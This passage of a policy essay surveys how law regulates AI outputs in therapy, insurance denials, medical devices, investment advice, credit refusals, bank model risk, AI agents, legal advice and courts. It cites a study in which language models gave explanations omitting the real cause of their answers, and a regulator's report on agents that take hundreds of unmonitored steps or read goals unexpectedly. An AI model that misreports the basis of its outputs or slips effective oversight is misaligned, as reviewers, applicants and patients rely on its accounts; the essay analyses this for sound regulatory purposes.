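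These laws mostly do not cover general-purpose chatbots. Illinois exempts public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy, and a general assistant is hardly "specifically programmed" for mental health care, the phrase used in Nevada's law. Someone with depression can therefore discuss it with an assistant not designed for that purpose, but cannot use a product built and tested as a therapist. The laws prevent people from mistaking software for a qualified professional, but they do less to keep vulnerable people away from unsuitable software.

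The Reason Foundation, in *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, argues that such laws could deny people safe and effective treatment. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas without enough mental health providers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*. Padilla's own bill to ban AI therapy in California passed the state senate 40–0 and the assembly 74–1, but the governor vetoed it on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026).

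If the law permits trials, they can establish whether an AI therapist is safe and effective. Vermont's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) exempts studies approved by an ethics or privacy board, and Colorado also allows supervised research. The Illinois Act has no such exemption, although legislators there have proposed one. Vermont's approach is better, because a ban that also blocks trials would stay in place even if the technology became good enough to justify lifting it.

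### Insurers' denials

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before agreeing to pay for it. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Any software the insurer uses must take into account information about the individual patient, not only data about groups. Since September 2025, Texas has also barred automated systems from making adverse decisions about medical necessity.

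California's law prohibits insurers from letting software decide to deny care, but allows them to approve care automatically. This is sensible, because a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave a patient untreated. However, the law does not reliably prevent software from driving denials. An insurer could show a physician the software's recommendation beside the patient's history and expect a signature within a minute. Patients have sued insurers over reviews that they say were little more than this.

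Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, goes further by requiring a medical director to review each denial individually, exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A regulator would need records of how long each review took and how often the director disagreed with the software to enforce this. State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves, and these plans cover most Americans who get health cover through work.

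### European and British device rules

European Union law has no equivalent of the fourth American criterion. Under Rule 11 of the 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an independent certifying body must assess it before sale. It moves up to class IIb or III if those decisions could cause serious or irreversible harm. For example, the FDA lists alerts about dangerous drug combinations among its examples of exempt software, whereas the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Snitem* (2017) that a program that checked a patient's prescriptions for interactions and excessive doses was a medical device.

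In early December 2026, the European Parliament had not yet voted on the Commission's proposal to reword Rule 11. COCIR's alternative, which relies on oversight by a health professional, would bring Europe closer to the American approach.

Great Britain still uses its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU rules. The regulations let manufacturers place much decision software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more of this software into higher classes. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025. That September, the agency set up a national commission on regulating AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026.

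### Reviewing a language model's explanation

The fourth American criterion assumes that a recommendation has a basis a doctor can inspect. Older decision software often applied rules from a guideline, so it could display the rule it used. A language model has no such rule. It can write a fluent explanation, but that explanation is also model output and may not describe what produced the recommendation.

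Turpin and colleagues showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) that a model's explanation can leave out the real cause of its answer. They gave two models example questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to pick the first option in new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Both models are outdated, but a doctor reading a newer model's explanation still cannot tell from the text alone whether it describes the real cause.

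The FDA has not said how the criterion applies to language models. The guidance mentions AI only in a list of methods that a maker might describe. Its examples suggest that a persuasive explanation would not be enough to meet the criterion. One program that ranks depression treatments remains a device partly because doctors cannot read the full reports of the studies behind its ranking or see which studies best match their patient.

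A doctor can often check a recommendation without knowing how the model reached it. Suppose the antibiotic assistant recommends a drug and explains that the patient is allergic to penicillin and that the hospital's guideline prefers this drug in such cases. The doctor can verify both claims in the allergy record and the guideline, then judge whether the recommendation follows from them. This works even if those claims didn't produce the recommendation.

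Checking the claims in an explanation won't reveal what it left out. If the notes also record failing kidneys and the assistant doesn't mention them, everything in its explanation can be true and the dose still dangerous. The doctor has to read the notes herself to find the omission, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save. Even the simpler checks would take 75 minutes a day for 25 patients, at three minutes per patient.

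Independent review is a workable criterion for language models only if the "basis" means sources and patient facts that the doctor can open, and if doctors actually use them. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the criterion. Such a test could give doctors a normal day's workload in which some recommendations rest on a planted false fact or leave out an important one, then measure how often doctors catch these errors and how often they override correct recommendations. Doctors who missed most of the planted errors would be relying mainly on the software, even if its maker did not intend them to.

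## Rules on financial advice and credit decisions

Financial regulators mostly license firms and set duties for how those firms treat customers, whatever tools they use. No US agency clears credit models for sale the way the FDA clears diagnostic devices. One reason is that whether an investment is suitable depends on the investor. A share fund that suits a 30-year-old saver may be reckless for someone who retires next year, so testing the software alone could not show that its recommendations are sound. Another reason is that bad advice often comes from how a firm earns money. Regulators can also inspect a firm's records and make it compensate customers.

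This approach leaves a licensed firm responsible for what its software does, but it also means that few rules require anyone to show that an output is right before a customer acts on it. In Britain, for example, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how financial firms treat customers. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) gives firms examples of good and poor practice, drawn partly from the FCA's supervisory work.

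### What advisers and brokers owe their clients

Suppose a woman of 58 has $200,000 in a share fund and asks whether to sell it before she retires in four years. Under the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an *investment adviser* is a person or company in the business of advising others about securities, such as shares and bonds, for compensation. An adviser who takes her as a client owes her a *fiduciary duty*, which means putting her interests first. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the Act, divides this into a duty of care, which requires the adviser to understand her finances and goals well enough to give advice in her best interest, and a duty of loyalty, which requires the adviser to fully disclose any conflict of interest so that she can decide whether to accept it.

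A broker carries out trades for customers and may also recommend them. Since June 2020, the SEC's Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation, and not to put their own interests first. This duty usually ends with the recommendation, whereas an adviser may have to keep monitoring the customer's account. The older standard for brokers, *suitability*, now applies mainly to recommendations outside the newer rule, such as those to institutions. It requires a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation fits the customer. If two funds both suit a customer but one pays the broker twice as much, suitability alone does not clearly stop the broker from choosing that one.

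These duties stay the same when AI produces the recommendation. FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, told its members in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. An adviser who forwards an AI system's suggestion to sell half the fund is as responsible for it as for his own advice. He needs a reasonable basis for it, but no rule sets how long he must spend checking it or how often the system may be wrong.

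Automated advisers, or robo-advisers, register under the same Act as human ones. A typical service collects the client's age, income and tolerance for losses, assigns a portfolio, and then buys and sells to keep it on target. The software's output determines these trades, without a person approving each one. Small advisers normally register with a state, but a firm that advises clients exclusively through an interactive website can register with the SEC. Since March 2025 such a firm has had to keep that website working and use it to advise more than one client. A registered firm must disclose how it works, run a compliance programme and submit to inspection, but registration does not mean that the SEC has tested its algorithm.

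In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule requiring advisers and brokers to identify conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour, and to eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interest first. For example, a trading app's software might detect that a flashing list of popular shares makes users trade more often, which earns the broker money. If the list isn't a recommendation, Regulation Best Interest doesn't apply to it. Critics objected that the SEC had defined the technology so broadly that an ordinary spreadsheet could qualify, and the agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The definition was too broad, but the withdrawal left no specific rule on software that influences investors without recommending anything.

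### The publisher exclusion and chatbots

The Advisers Act excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm because of his criminal convictions, one of them for misappropriating a client's money. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended shares to buy and sell, and the SEC sued to stop him.

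The Court ruled for Lowe, concluding that Congress had meant to regulate personal advice and that his newsletters fell within the exclusion as long as they stayed impersonal. Every subscriber received the same recommendations, whatever their circumstances. The newsletters also had to offer genuine commentary rather than disguised promotion, and they had to appear regularly and not be timed to particular market events.

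Suppose the woman of 58 asks a general-purpose chatbot her question, and it replies that she should move 40% of the fund into short-term bonds because she retires in four years and has no other savings. This answer doesn't fit the exclusion. It may be genuine commentary, but it isn't impersonal, since it depends on facts about her, and it has no general and regular circulation, since only she receives it, when she asks. An explanation of what a bond fund is would need no exclusion, because it doesn't advise her about any investment. An opinion on whether one company's shares are overpriced is harder to classify, because the chatbot might give everyone much the same opinion, as a newsletter would, but writes it on request.

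A later case involved a service closer to a chatbot than a newsletter. In 2000 a federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the SEC's case against Yun Soo Oh Park, known as "Tokyo Joe", who sold share tips through a website, emails and a chat room. The SEC alleged that he advised some subscribers individually and promoted shares he was about to sell. Selling advice online to a large audience did not automatically make him a publisher.

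If the exclusion doesn't cover the chatbot's maker, the maker is an investment adviser only if it is in the business of advising on securities and receives compensation for it. The maker can argue that subscribers pay for a general assistant that also writes recipes and code. But SEC staff have long interpreted compensation as any economic benefit. They have also treated people as being in the business if they give specific investment advice on more than rare, isolated occasions, and a popular chatbot may give such advice thousands of times a day.

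The maker's best reply is that *Lowe* was concerned with personal relationships of trust, which a user may not have with a software company. The Court also did not settle how far the constitutional right to free speech protects personal investment advice. Even so, a chatbot that regularly tells individuals which securities to buy or sell looks more like an adviser than a publisher, and a disclaimer that "this is not financial advice" doesn't change the content of the answer. If its maker isn't registered, the woman gets a personal recommendation without the protections a registered adviser would owe her.

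### Guidance, targeted support and advice in Britain

British law long gave firms two main options for helping customers, and in April 2026 it added a third between them. *Guidance* gives information without recommending a course of action, such as explaining the ways to draw money from a pension. *Regulated advice* from an authorised firm usually means a personal recommendation based on the customer's circumstances, such as telling her to move £50,000 into a named fund. Many people could not afford full advice, and firms kept their guidance vague because they feared it would count as regulated advice.

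*Targeted support* allows an authorised firm with the right permission to suggest a product or course of action designed for a group of people with similar circumstances. A pension provider might define a group of customers under 70 who withdraw more than 8% of their savings each year, and suggest that they withdraw less. The firm must have grounds to think the suggestion suits people with those characteristics, and must check that the customer belongs to the group. It must also make clear that it hasn't assessed everything about her.

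The scheme has two gates. The firm approves the group and its suggestion once, before use (a system-level gate), then checks whether each customer fits the group (an output-level gate). AI could sort customers and explain the approved suggestion in plain language. But a language model that composed a new recommendation from everything a customer had told it would probably be giving regulated advice. One weakness of the scheme is that a customer may fit the group in every respect the firm checks but differ in one that matters. For example, a 68-year-old with a terminal illness may have good reason to withdraw 12% a year.

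A general-purpose chatbot has no clear place in this scheme. A company that advises people on the merits of particular investments as a business, without authorisation, commits an offence unless an exclusion applies. The British exclusion for newspapers and similar services covers only publications whose principal purpose is not to give investment advice. A general-purpose chatbot would pass that test more easily than the American test, but its maker would first have to show that a private conversation counts as a publication or a regularly updated information service.

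### Reasons for refusing credit

US law regulates credit decisions directly. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The duty is the same whether a loan officer made the decision, approved a model's proposal or had no part in it.

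The reasons a lender gives for rejecting an applicant must accurately describe the factors it considered. Under Regulation B, a lender can't tell her only that she failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The lender doesn't have to explain why a factor counted against her, and official commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

Take the bank that automatically refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 8%. Suppose its model uses hundreds of variables, but two of them account for one applicant's result. Her card balances are at 92% of their limits, and she took out another loan last month. With everything else about her unchanged, the model would give these estimates:

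| | No recent loan | Recent loan |
|---|---|---|
| Low card balances | 4% | 4% |
| High card balances | 5% | 9% |

It would be unacceptable for a lender to tell a rejected applicant only, "Your score was below our minimum," or to pick "insufficient income" from a standard checklist if the applicant's income had not counted against them. The lender could acceptably write, "Your card balances are too high compared with your limits, and you recently took out another loan." The applicant could then dispute either fact or change it before applying again.

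Identifying the main reason is harder. Starting from 4%, high balances add one percentage point and the recent loan then adds four, so the loan looks more important. In the opposite order, the loan adds nothing and the balances add five, so the balances look more important. A common method, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, averages each factor's contribution over every possible order, which here gives three points to the balances and two to the loan. A lender that named only one factor would mislead her, because the combination led to the refusal.

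The commentary offers methods suited to older scorecards, in which each factor earns a fixed number of points. For example, a lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who narrowly passed. The lender may use other methods that give substantially similar results, but complex models have no fixed points to compare, so two careful lenders could give different reasons for the same refusal. A language model's own account of a refusal is a poor source because it can leave out the real cause, as Turpin and colleagues showed. Giving the applicant a fluent but false reason would break the rule even if the refusal was sound.

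The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers Regulation B for most lenders, stated in 2022 that lenders must give reasons for adverse credit decisions even when their model is too complex to explain. In 2023 it added that choosing the nearest item on a sample form is not enough if that item does not reflect the real reason. Both statements interpreted a duty that already existed under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B and remains in force. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B concerned discrimination and would not change the duty to give reasons. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's highest court treated a credit score as itself an automated decision where lenders rely heavily on it.

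The duty to give reasons is in effect a precondition for using a model, even though the notice comes after the refusal, because a lender should not use a model to refuse applicants until it can extract true reasons from it. This precondition is limited, since a reason can be true and specific while the model is still wrong about the applicant. For example, an applicant may have a recent loan, as the notice states, but the lender may be wrong to think that people like her tend not to repay.

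### How banks validate their models

Banks also have a check on whether a model is right. In 2011, two of the main US bank regulators issued joint guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. The regulators were the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Their guidance became the standard framework for large banks.

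Under that framework, the people who *validate* a model did not build it and have no stake in its approval. They check whether its theory and data make sense, then compare its predictions with what happened. If a model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should have defaulted. If the model was accurate and the defaults were independent, the number would usually fall between 36 and 64. If 80 defaulted, the model probably understates the risk, and the bank should correct it or restrict its use.

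The 2011 guidance also called for *effective challenge*, meaning criticism by people with enough expertise, independence and authority to get a model changed. A junior analyst who finds the 80 defaults but cannot delay the launch does not meet this standard. Validators can approve a model for limited purposes, such as loans to salaried employees but not to the self-employed. Staff then monitor the model, because one built in a strong economy may fail in a recession.

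This condition is stricter than the FDA's test for exempting decision support software, which does not require anyone to measure accuracy. But it is meant to protect the bank, and it detects some errors much better than others. A bank records a loss when a borrower defaults, but it usually never finds out that someone it refused would have repaid. Comparing predictions with outcomes therefore gives the bank little information about wrongful refusals unless it lends to some applicants near the approval cutoff as a test or obtains data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders.

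On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced its 2011 letter, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined in issuing the new text. According to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the revision keeps validation, monitoring and controls on use, but does not set enforceable standards. A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for failing to follow it. The regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The revision also keeps effective challenge, according to RegAlert's summary, *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

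The revised guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, as well as generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* points out that other AI models remain covered. The guidance therefore covers a machine-learning model that estimates the applicant's 9% chance of default, but not a language model that reads her bank statements and recommends refusing her. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that the regulators also rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance for examining credit scoring models.

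Despite the exclusion, banks that use language models must still manage risk and give applicants reasons. But the main written framework for independent testing now omits the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict. In April the regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Until they issue something more specific, a careful bank can still apply the same steps by having independent staff test the language model on past applications with known outcomes, and limiting it to the kinds of case in which it did well.

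### AI agents and the limits of live review

An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, so a bank may have to supervise a long chain of steps instead of a single score. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, addressed this in a June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The report offers firms 12 non-binding practices.

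The board refers to "the impracticality of real-time human monitoring of agent decisions" as firms use more agents. It notes that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake at any of them. If a task takes 200 steps and the agent gets each one right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it completes only about 82% of tasks without error. A bank that ran 1,000 such tasks a day would have 200,000 steps to check. Spending five seconds on each would occupy about 35 people full time, and five seconds is rarely enough to notice a subtle mistake.

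The FSB therefore lists human approval of every decision as only one of six forms of oversight, suited to cases where accuracy matters more than speed. People can also step in only when needed, or set an agent's limits in advance. Other AI can watch for problems and alert staff, a "kill switch" can stop the system, and customers can appeal against a result such as a refused loan. The board calls the belief that "human involvement ensures effective oversight" a misconception, and wants firms to check whether their oversight works, for example by investigating reviewers who approve everything without changes.

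The FSB suggests reserving human approval for high-risk steps and for anything beyond the task the agent was given. A bank might require one or two people to approve payments above a certain value, and could deny agents direct access to the payment system. If three steps in each of the 1,000 daily tasks needed approval and each check took a minute, the checks would take a manageable 50 hours, or about six people's working days. But requiring approval only for payments above £10,000 would not stop an agent from wrongly sending £2,000 fifty times, so the bank would also need a limit on the total. A reviewer who sees only the final payment may also not notice that the agent misread an invoice 100 steps earlier.

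People can also keep review manageable by approving rules instead of individual actions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a board case study in which a bank's AI agent proposes rules for detecting card fraud, and analysts review every new rule before it takes effect. The agent helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the system helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with a year earlier. Analysts have time to study each rule properly because they review it once, before it affects thousands of payments. The approved rules then determine which payments get flagged, so this works only if the bank also tracks how many honest customers they stop.

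Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives from the Bank of England and the FSB thought retaining overall accountability was more important than approving individual outputs. Approval is a chance to stop a wrong payment before it is made, while accountability gives the customer someone to pursue afterwards.

The final version, published on 15 October 2026, put more weight on approval. Firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The board also dropped its earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees" and warned instead that they "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". Dropping that advice makes sense for approval limits. A bank can raise a new employee's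 payment limit after a year of good work because it has a fair idea of how people behave when the work changes. An agent's clean record on routine invoices is weaker evidence of what it will do with an unusual one.

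## Rules on legal advice and on AI in courts

Law, like medicine, reserves certain work for licensed people. Every US state bars unlicensed people from practising law, and New York also bars ordinary companies. But no agency reviews legal software before it is sold, whereas the FDA reviews riskier medical devices. The rules mostly control who may give legal advice and what lawyers and judges must do before relying on AI output.

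### Legal information and legal advice

*Legal information* explains the law or a court procedure in general terms. *Legal advice* applies the law to one person's situation and recommends what to do. Suppose a New York landlord sues a tenant for unpaid rent after her heating has been broken for two months. A court clerk may tell her that tenants normally have ten days to answer and hand her the form. A clerk who told her to claim a rent reduction because of the heating would be giving legal advice. Anyone who gives others legal advice without a licence commits *unauthorised practice*, though the definition varies by state. The tenant may work out her own defence, because people may represent themselves.

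Courts drew this line in disputes about self-help products. In 1965 Norman Dacey, who was not a lawyer, published *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions for passing on property through trusts. A lawyers' association sued him, and New York's highest court ruled for him in 1967 because a book for the general public creates no relationship of trust with a particular reader. In 1978 Florida's supreme court let Marilyn Brumbaugh, who ran a secretarial service, sell divorce forms and type in what customers wrote, but not advise them on which forms they needed or how to complete them.

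Form software was harder to classify because it responds to the user's answers. In 1999 a federal court in Texas banned *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that helped people write wills and contracts. Within months the state legislature exempted software clearly labelled as no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban. In 2007 another federal appeals court ruled against a website that prepared bankruptcy papers, because it chose which property its customers should claim the right to keep. Courts were more likely to treat a seller as practising law when its product made more of the user's choices.

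A chatbot that asks the tenant about her flat, picks the heating defence and drafts her answer does at least as much as the bankruptcy website. In New York, its maker would have trouble arguing that it only provides information. The maker could compare it to Dacey's book, since anyone can use it, but the book gave every reader the same text. In Texas, a prominent disclaimer might be enough. In England and Wales, anyone may give legal advice, and only certain tasks, such as conducting a lawsuit for someone else, require authorisation. Regulators in a few places have licensed AI-based law firms.

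American AI makers may also invoke free speech. Upsolve, a non-profit organisation, wanted to train volunteers without law licences to help New Yorkers answer debt lawsuits on a standard state form. In 2022 a judge blocked the state from enforcing its licensing rules against the programme. An appeals court set the order aside and sent the case back in September 2025 because the judge had applied too strict a test to the rules.

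Unauthorised-practice law restricts who may give legal advice but lets anyone give legal information, whether or not either is correct. This distinction doesn't match the risk to a tenant. A chatbot that tells her she has thirty days to answer an eviction case is giving information, but she could lose her home if the deadline is wrong. Correct advice about her heating could save her money and still be unlawful. A strict ban would also harm people who can't afford a lawyer. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites an estimate that low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their civil legal problems.

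### Bills on chatbots that give professional advice

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) would let users sue for damages if a chatbot gave a "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unauthorised practice if it came from a person. According to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, the bill covers whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot but not a developer that only licenses the technology, and a notice that the chatbot isn't human is no defence. A legal aid group that set up a chatbot for tenants could therefore be liable while the company that trained the underlying model was not.

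The bill left committee on a 6–0 vote, StateScoop reported, and reached third reading in the Senate on 4 March 2026, according to Dechert. The Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on 5 June, the last action listed in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025). It will lapse when the 2025–2026 session ends unless both houses pass it first.

*New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) objects that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation, its stated target, and leaves courts to guess where information ends and unauthorised practice begins. The objection is sound, because a chatbot could break the rule without claiming to be a lawyer, and cautious operators might stop answering tenants' questions. But the bill would improve on existing law in one way, by letting users recover their actual damages, plus costs and attorneys' fees if the violation was wilful.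 A tenant who received good advice would therefore have little to sue for, so operators would have a reason to make their answers accurate.

Other states have considered milder measures. Gluck and Fryc, who track chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, include a category for bills that require a disclaimer on legal, financial or medical advice. Several laws that states passed in 2026 address other dangers. Oregon's law on companion chatbots, for example, requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

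### What lawyers must do before using AI output

If the tenant hires a lawyer, the lawyer may use the same chatbot, but professional duties apply to whatever the lawyer does with its output. The American Bar Association (ABA) explained how these duties apply in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. The opinion is not binding, but most states base their conduct rules on the ABA's model rules.

The duty of *competence* requires a lawyer to have the knowledge and skill that a matter needs, which the ABA takes to include a reasonable understanding of what an AI tool can and cannot do. How much he must verify depends on the tool and the task. He may check less if earlier testing gave him a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". In the ABA's example, a lawyer who has a tool summarise many long contracts need not read them all if he has checked its summaries against a smaller set of the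 contracts and found them accurate.

The ABA set no minimum size for the test, and a small test can miss a high error rate. Suppose the lawyer checks 20 summaries and finds no mistakes. A tool that gets 14% of summaries wrong would still pass such a test about one time in 20, and it would get about 42 of the next 300 summaries wrong. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the lawyer would have to check about 300 summaries and find no mistakes.

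The duty of *supervision* requires managing lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that colleagues and assistants follow the rules, so a firm should have a policy on AI and train its staff. The duty of *candour* forbids lawyers from knowingly making false statements of law or fact to a court, and requires them to correct any they have made. They must also disclose any binding decision they know of that goes against their client, if the other side has not disclosed it. A lawyer who never learns of such a decision because an AI tool missed it has not breached this duty, but may not have been competent.

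Of lawyers' existing duties, certifying court filings comes closest to a required check on each AI output before it is used. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, he believes the legal arguments have a proper basis and the factual claims have or are likely to have evidence behind them. Every filing needs its own certification, and courts have sanctioned many lawyers who signed filings that cited invented cases. But the rule covers only what goes to court. When a lawyer sends an injured client a program's $55,000 valuation of the claim, no certification is required, and the client has to rely on the lawyer's competence.

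Part 161 of New York's court rules, an AI-specific rule in force since 1 June 2026, permits AI in filings and includes a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge adopts it, people who file documents must "carefully review" them and "independently ensure" that they contain no fabricated material. The Alexandria division of the federal court for eastern Virginia plans no standing orders on AI and will instead rely on sanctions in individual cases, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause*.

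These duties also apply to people who represent themselves. A tenant without a lawyer must sign her answer, and her signature counts as a certification under New York's rules, even though she is less able than a lawyer to check what the chatbot wrote. Her situation is increasingly common. Williams cites a study of 1,600 federal civil complaints in which the share that a detector flagged as containing AI-written text rose from about 1% in 2023 to 18% in 2026.

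### Instructions without error rates

Williams, who works for the New York courts, analysed the rules, policies, bar reports and training materials that guide lawyers, litigants and judges in the state. Nearly all contain the same instructions to understand the tool, verify its output, then review and certify the document, but they include little guidance on how to do so. The documents call for error rates and independent tests of legal AI, but the state bar association concedes that no independent studies or benchmarks are available.

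Williams found training, checklists, written policies and small private trials in place of that evidence. A bar association report tells legal aid organisations to work out their own error rates, although they have little money or expertise for it. It also suggests tracking the percentage of outputs that staff accept on first review. A high percentage could mean that the tool is reliable or that the reviewers are lenient. The only way to tell is to give reviewers cases with known errors and measure what share they catch.

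As in medicine, omissions are harder to catch than false statements. A lawyer can look up an invented citation in minutes, but Williams concludes that reviewing a draft cannot reveal a missing court decision "even in principle", and that the lawyer has to redo the work. His conclusion holds for tenants and for lawyers working outside their specialty, but it is too strong for experienced housing lawyers, who would notice if a draft left out the leading case on broken heating.

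Williams studied documents, so his work can't show how often lawyers in New York miss errors. He reports that a lawyer at one firm filed invented material even though the firm had a written policy requiring verification. He would replace improvised local approaches with shared tests that measure how often each tool fails at each task. A lawyer couldn't use the results to determine whether a particular draft is correct, but she could use them to decide which parts to check first.

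### What judges may hand over

In a survey cited by Williams, more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research.

The best-known American ruling on algorithms in sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores' accuracy because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, and that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him.

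The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider the scores but may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, and that some studies have questioned whether the program rates minority offenders too harshly. In *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials*, Singh and Devi (2026) describe the ruling as a warning about balancing efficiency against transparency.

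*Loomis* prevents a risk score from deciding a sentence on its own, but does much less to prevent it from driving one. A judge who has seen "high risk" can nearly always find support for a long sentence in the person's record, and may sincerely believe that the record was the reason for it. The trial judge in *Loomis* said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, but nobody could check that claim. Researchers could measure how much scores change sentences by giving many judges the same case files, some with scores and some without.

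Newer policies on generative AI draw a similar distinction. An advisory committee of the New York courts says a judge may delegate drafting but not judgment. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions judges against delegating core functions such as deciding cases. The guidance for judges in England and Wales says AI is a poor way for judges to find new legal information that they cannot verify independently.

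Drafting and judgment are hard to separate because a draft ruling contains a result and reasons for it. A judge who forms a view before asking for a draft is using AI to write, but one who starts with the draft and then considers whether it seems right may let the output drive the ruling while complying with the same policy. New York's policy for judges and court staff is firmer about particular tools. It treats general-purpose AI as unsuitable for legal writing and research, and it requires court administrators to approve tools. Williams points out that approval means a product is technologically safe to use, not that it suits any particular task.

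### AI output as evidence

Judges also decide whether a jury may hear about an AI system's output. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The party offering the opinion must show that it more likely than not meets these requirements. Since *Daubert* (1993), judges have considered whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which looks mainly at general acceptance. Singh and Devi argue that many AI tools would fail *Daubert* without independent validation, because vendors protect their methods as trade secrets and error rates change with the data.

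Rule 702 applies to experts who use AI, and lawyers can question them about that use. In September 2026, an expert witness's use of ChatGPT to help write his report backfired in a multimillion-dollar trial, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The rule may not apply when no expert testifies. For example, a police officer could run a facial recognition search, print the match and present it in court without knowing how the program works.

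A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would close a gap in the current rules by applying the standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It went out for public comment in August 2025. Some commenters said the problem it addresses had not yet arisen, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said it was already arising. A critic in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objected that judges would have to rule on the reliability of training data.

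The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) declined to advance the rule in May but redrafted it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional cases, other proof would be enough, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. Under the draft note, judges should ask whether the training data represents the people involved, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators have examined it.

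The committee's parent body sent the rule back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that the rule could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project.

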